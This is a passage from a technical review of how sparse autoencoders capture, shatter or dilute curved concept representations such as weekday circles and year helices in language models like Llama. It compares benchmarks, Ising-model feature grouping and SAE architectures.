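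They worry that common curves could use up features that would otherwise represent rarer concepts. In an extreme simulation, a single curved concept took up so many features that an SAE with 100 million of them found only three million concepts. But when the points also varied in their distance from the centre, their trained SAEs stopped adding useful features early. Real curves may be more like this. For example, Gupta and colleagues found that activations moved 21% to 27% closer to the centre of the weekday circle when a sentence left two days equally likely.

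### A benchmark with known shapes

To see when each arrangement occurs, Bhalla and colleagues built data from known shapes. They used six versions each of eight types of shape, including circles, spheres, helices and Möbius strips. They placed these 48 shapes at random orientations in a 128-dimensional space and scaled them to the same typical size. Each data point was the sum of one point from each of four randomly chosen shapes, plus a little noise.

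They then trained SAEs with 512 features that kept only the k largest feature strengths, for k between 3 and 25. To score compact capture, they chose a few decoder vectors for each shape, set all other feature strengths to zero, and measured how much of the shape's contribution the SAE still reconstructed.

| Features active at once | Arrangement | Pattern of joint activity |
|---|---|---|
| Few | Shattering, with features shared between unrelated shapes | Groups hard to see |
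| Intermediate | Compact capture | Clear groups, one per shape, at about 8 to 16 |
| Many | Dilution, with redundant features at every point | Groups break into fragments |

The capture score peaked near k = 4, which doesn't fit well with the clear groups at 8 to 16. The shapes average about 2.6 dimensions each, so describing four of them exactly takes roughly ten numbers. An SAE with four active features can't do that with shared coordinates, so the groups are probably the better guide to where compact capture occurs.

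The benchmark is also easier for an SAE than a language model would be. All 48 shapes together need 126 dimensions, which just fit into the 128 available. In a language model, superposition would cause more interference between features, which the SAE would have to separate.

### Dilution in Llama's SAEs

Bhalla and colleagues also trained 25 SAEs of five designs on Llama's layer 19, with 32,768 or 65,536 features each, and analysed those that explained more than 85% of the variance. As more features were included, the capture score kept rising well past the number of dimensions of each shape before it levelled off. These SAEs therefore dilute the curves, spreading each one over many features instead of capturing it compactly.

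Individual features cover regions of different sizes. In Goodfire's *Can SAEs Capture Neural Geometry?*, a summary of the same work, for example, a feature labelled "Cold weather and its effects" is active at one end of the temperature curve, and one for extreme heat is active at the other. For calendar years, most of the SAEs had features for the last digit, which were active every ten years, and others for the decade.

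The year features suggest that a curve can contain parallelograms for some relations and not others. If the helix makes one turn per decade, moving ten years ahead always adds the same vector along its axis. Moving one year ahead also rotates the point around the axis, so the direction of the offset changes from year to year. In the SAE codes, a decade feature plus a digit feature would put 1973, 1977, 1983 and 1987 at the corners of a parallelogram.

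An SAE can thus preserve a shape in its reconstructions even if no single decoder vector shows it. The feature activations can also show the shape if neighbouring features are active on some of the same inputs. Peng and colleagues took texts about the 366 possible dates and kept only the activations of 12 month-related features from their largest SAE. Plotting these activations recovered the year as a circle. The plot doesn't use the decoder vectors, so the circle comes entirely from which features are active together and how strongly.

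Bhalla and colleagues compared several ways of viewing the days and colours using three SAE features per concept. The clearest view came from projecting the activations onto the space spanned by the three features' decoder vectors. Only the axes of this view come from the SAE, so it shows that the three features identify the right region of the model's space, but not that their codes contain the whole shape.

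### Finding groups from joint activity

Someone searching for unknown curves first has to find out which features belong together. Bhalla and colleagues do this with an Ising model, which physicists developed to describe magnets. For each feature i, let sᵢ be +1 when it is active and −1 when it isn't. The model gives each pattern of activity a probability

p(s) ∝ exp( Σ Jᵢⱼ sᵢ sⱼ + Σ hᵢ sᵢ )

where the first sum runs over pairs of features. The number hᵢ accounts for how often feature i is active overall. The coupling Jᵢⱼ is positive if two features tend to be active together and negative if they tend to exclude each other, after allowing for all the other features. It is zero if neither tells us anything about the other once the rest are known.

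Compact capture gives positive couplings, because the features in the group are active together. Shattering gives negative couplings, because Monday's feature is inactive when Tuesday's is active. Dilution gives a mixture of both. Grouping features by the absolute size of their couplings can therefore find all three arrangements, although the mixture makes diluted groups harder to separate.

As a check, they took three features each for colours, days and temperature and compared five measures of similarity. The couplings clearly separated the three concepts, as did the simpler probability that one feature is active given that another is, but the cosine between decoder vectors did not. The test covered only nine features, though, and Engels and colleagues did find circles by clustering features by cosine similarity. Both results make sense if neighbouring vectors on a densely covered curve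 are nearly parallel, while the shared coordinates of a compact group can be perpendicular.

When they applied the method to a whole SAE, they found groups of features for temperature, colours, political bias and, unexpectedly, degrees of measurement error in scientific texts. They still call such grouping a workaround, because many features respond to more than one concept. Negative couplings are also hard to detect between rare features. Two unrelated features that are each active on one token in a thousand would coincide only once in a million tokens, so it takes a very large sample to show that two features coincide less often than chance would predict.

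### How the SAE's design affects the result

Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *Projecting Assumptions*, argue that every SAE design favours concepts of a certain shape. In a ReLU SAE, which sets negative values to zero, each feature is active on one side of a flat boundary. The same is true of JumpReLU, the threshold design in Gemma Scope, so both suit concepts that a flat boundary can separate from the rest. A TopK SAE keeps only a fixed number of the most active features for each input, which suits concepts that lie at different angles and each need the same number of features.

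In one experiment, they trained SAEs on clusters of points in a plane, with each cluster standing for a concept. A straight line could separate any outer cluster from all the others, but not an inner one. They scored each feature from 0 to 1 by how completely and exclusively it picked out a cluster. The best ReLU and JumpReLU features scored 1 on an outer cluster, but never above 0.5 on an inner one. TopK features scored about the same on both, but not especially well. SpaDE, their own design, scored 1 on both. It measures the distance from each input to a set of learned points, so its features can cover small regions anywhere.

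A state in the middle of the weekday circle would be hard for ReLU in the same way, because any half of the plane that contains the centre also contains some of the days. The designs also differ on real days. When Bhalla and colleagues coloured the space around Llama's weekday circle by the most active feature, they found wedges for TopK and straight boundaries for SAEs that penalise the sum of the strengths.

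SpaDE's success on separate clusters doesn't carry over easily to language models, where it explained only about 62% of the variance in Llama's activations. One reason, according to Bhalla and colleagues, is that when an activation is the sum of a day and a month, a learned point close to it represents only one combination of the two. Covering every combination of 7 days and 12 months takes 84 points, while an SAE that adds features needs only 19 features. Hindupur and colleagues had concentrated on mutually exclusive concepts, for which this problem doesn't arise.

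Newer SAE designs still add features together but give each feature several directions. Dalili (2026), in *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability*, shows that with a fixed limit on active features, the number of single decoder vectors needed for an accurate reconstruction can grow exponentially with a concept's dimension, so Dalili's SAE learns a small subspace for each feature. *Guided Group Featurizers (GGF)* (2026) describes a related family that switches whole groups of directions on and off together. If such a feature captured the days of the week, its coordinates would show each day's position on the circle, and a researcher could test directly whether "next day" is a rotation.
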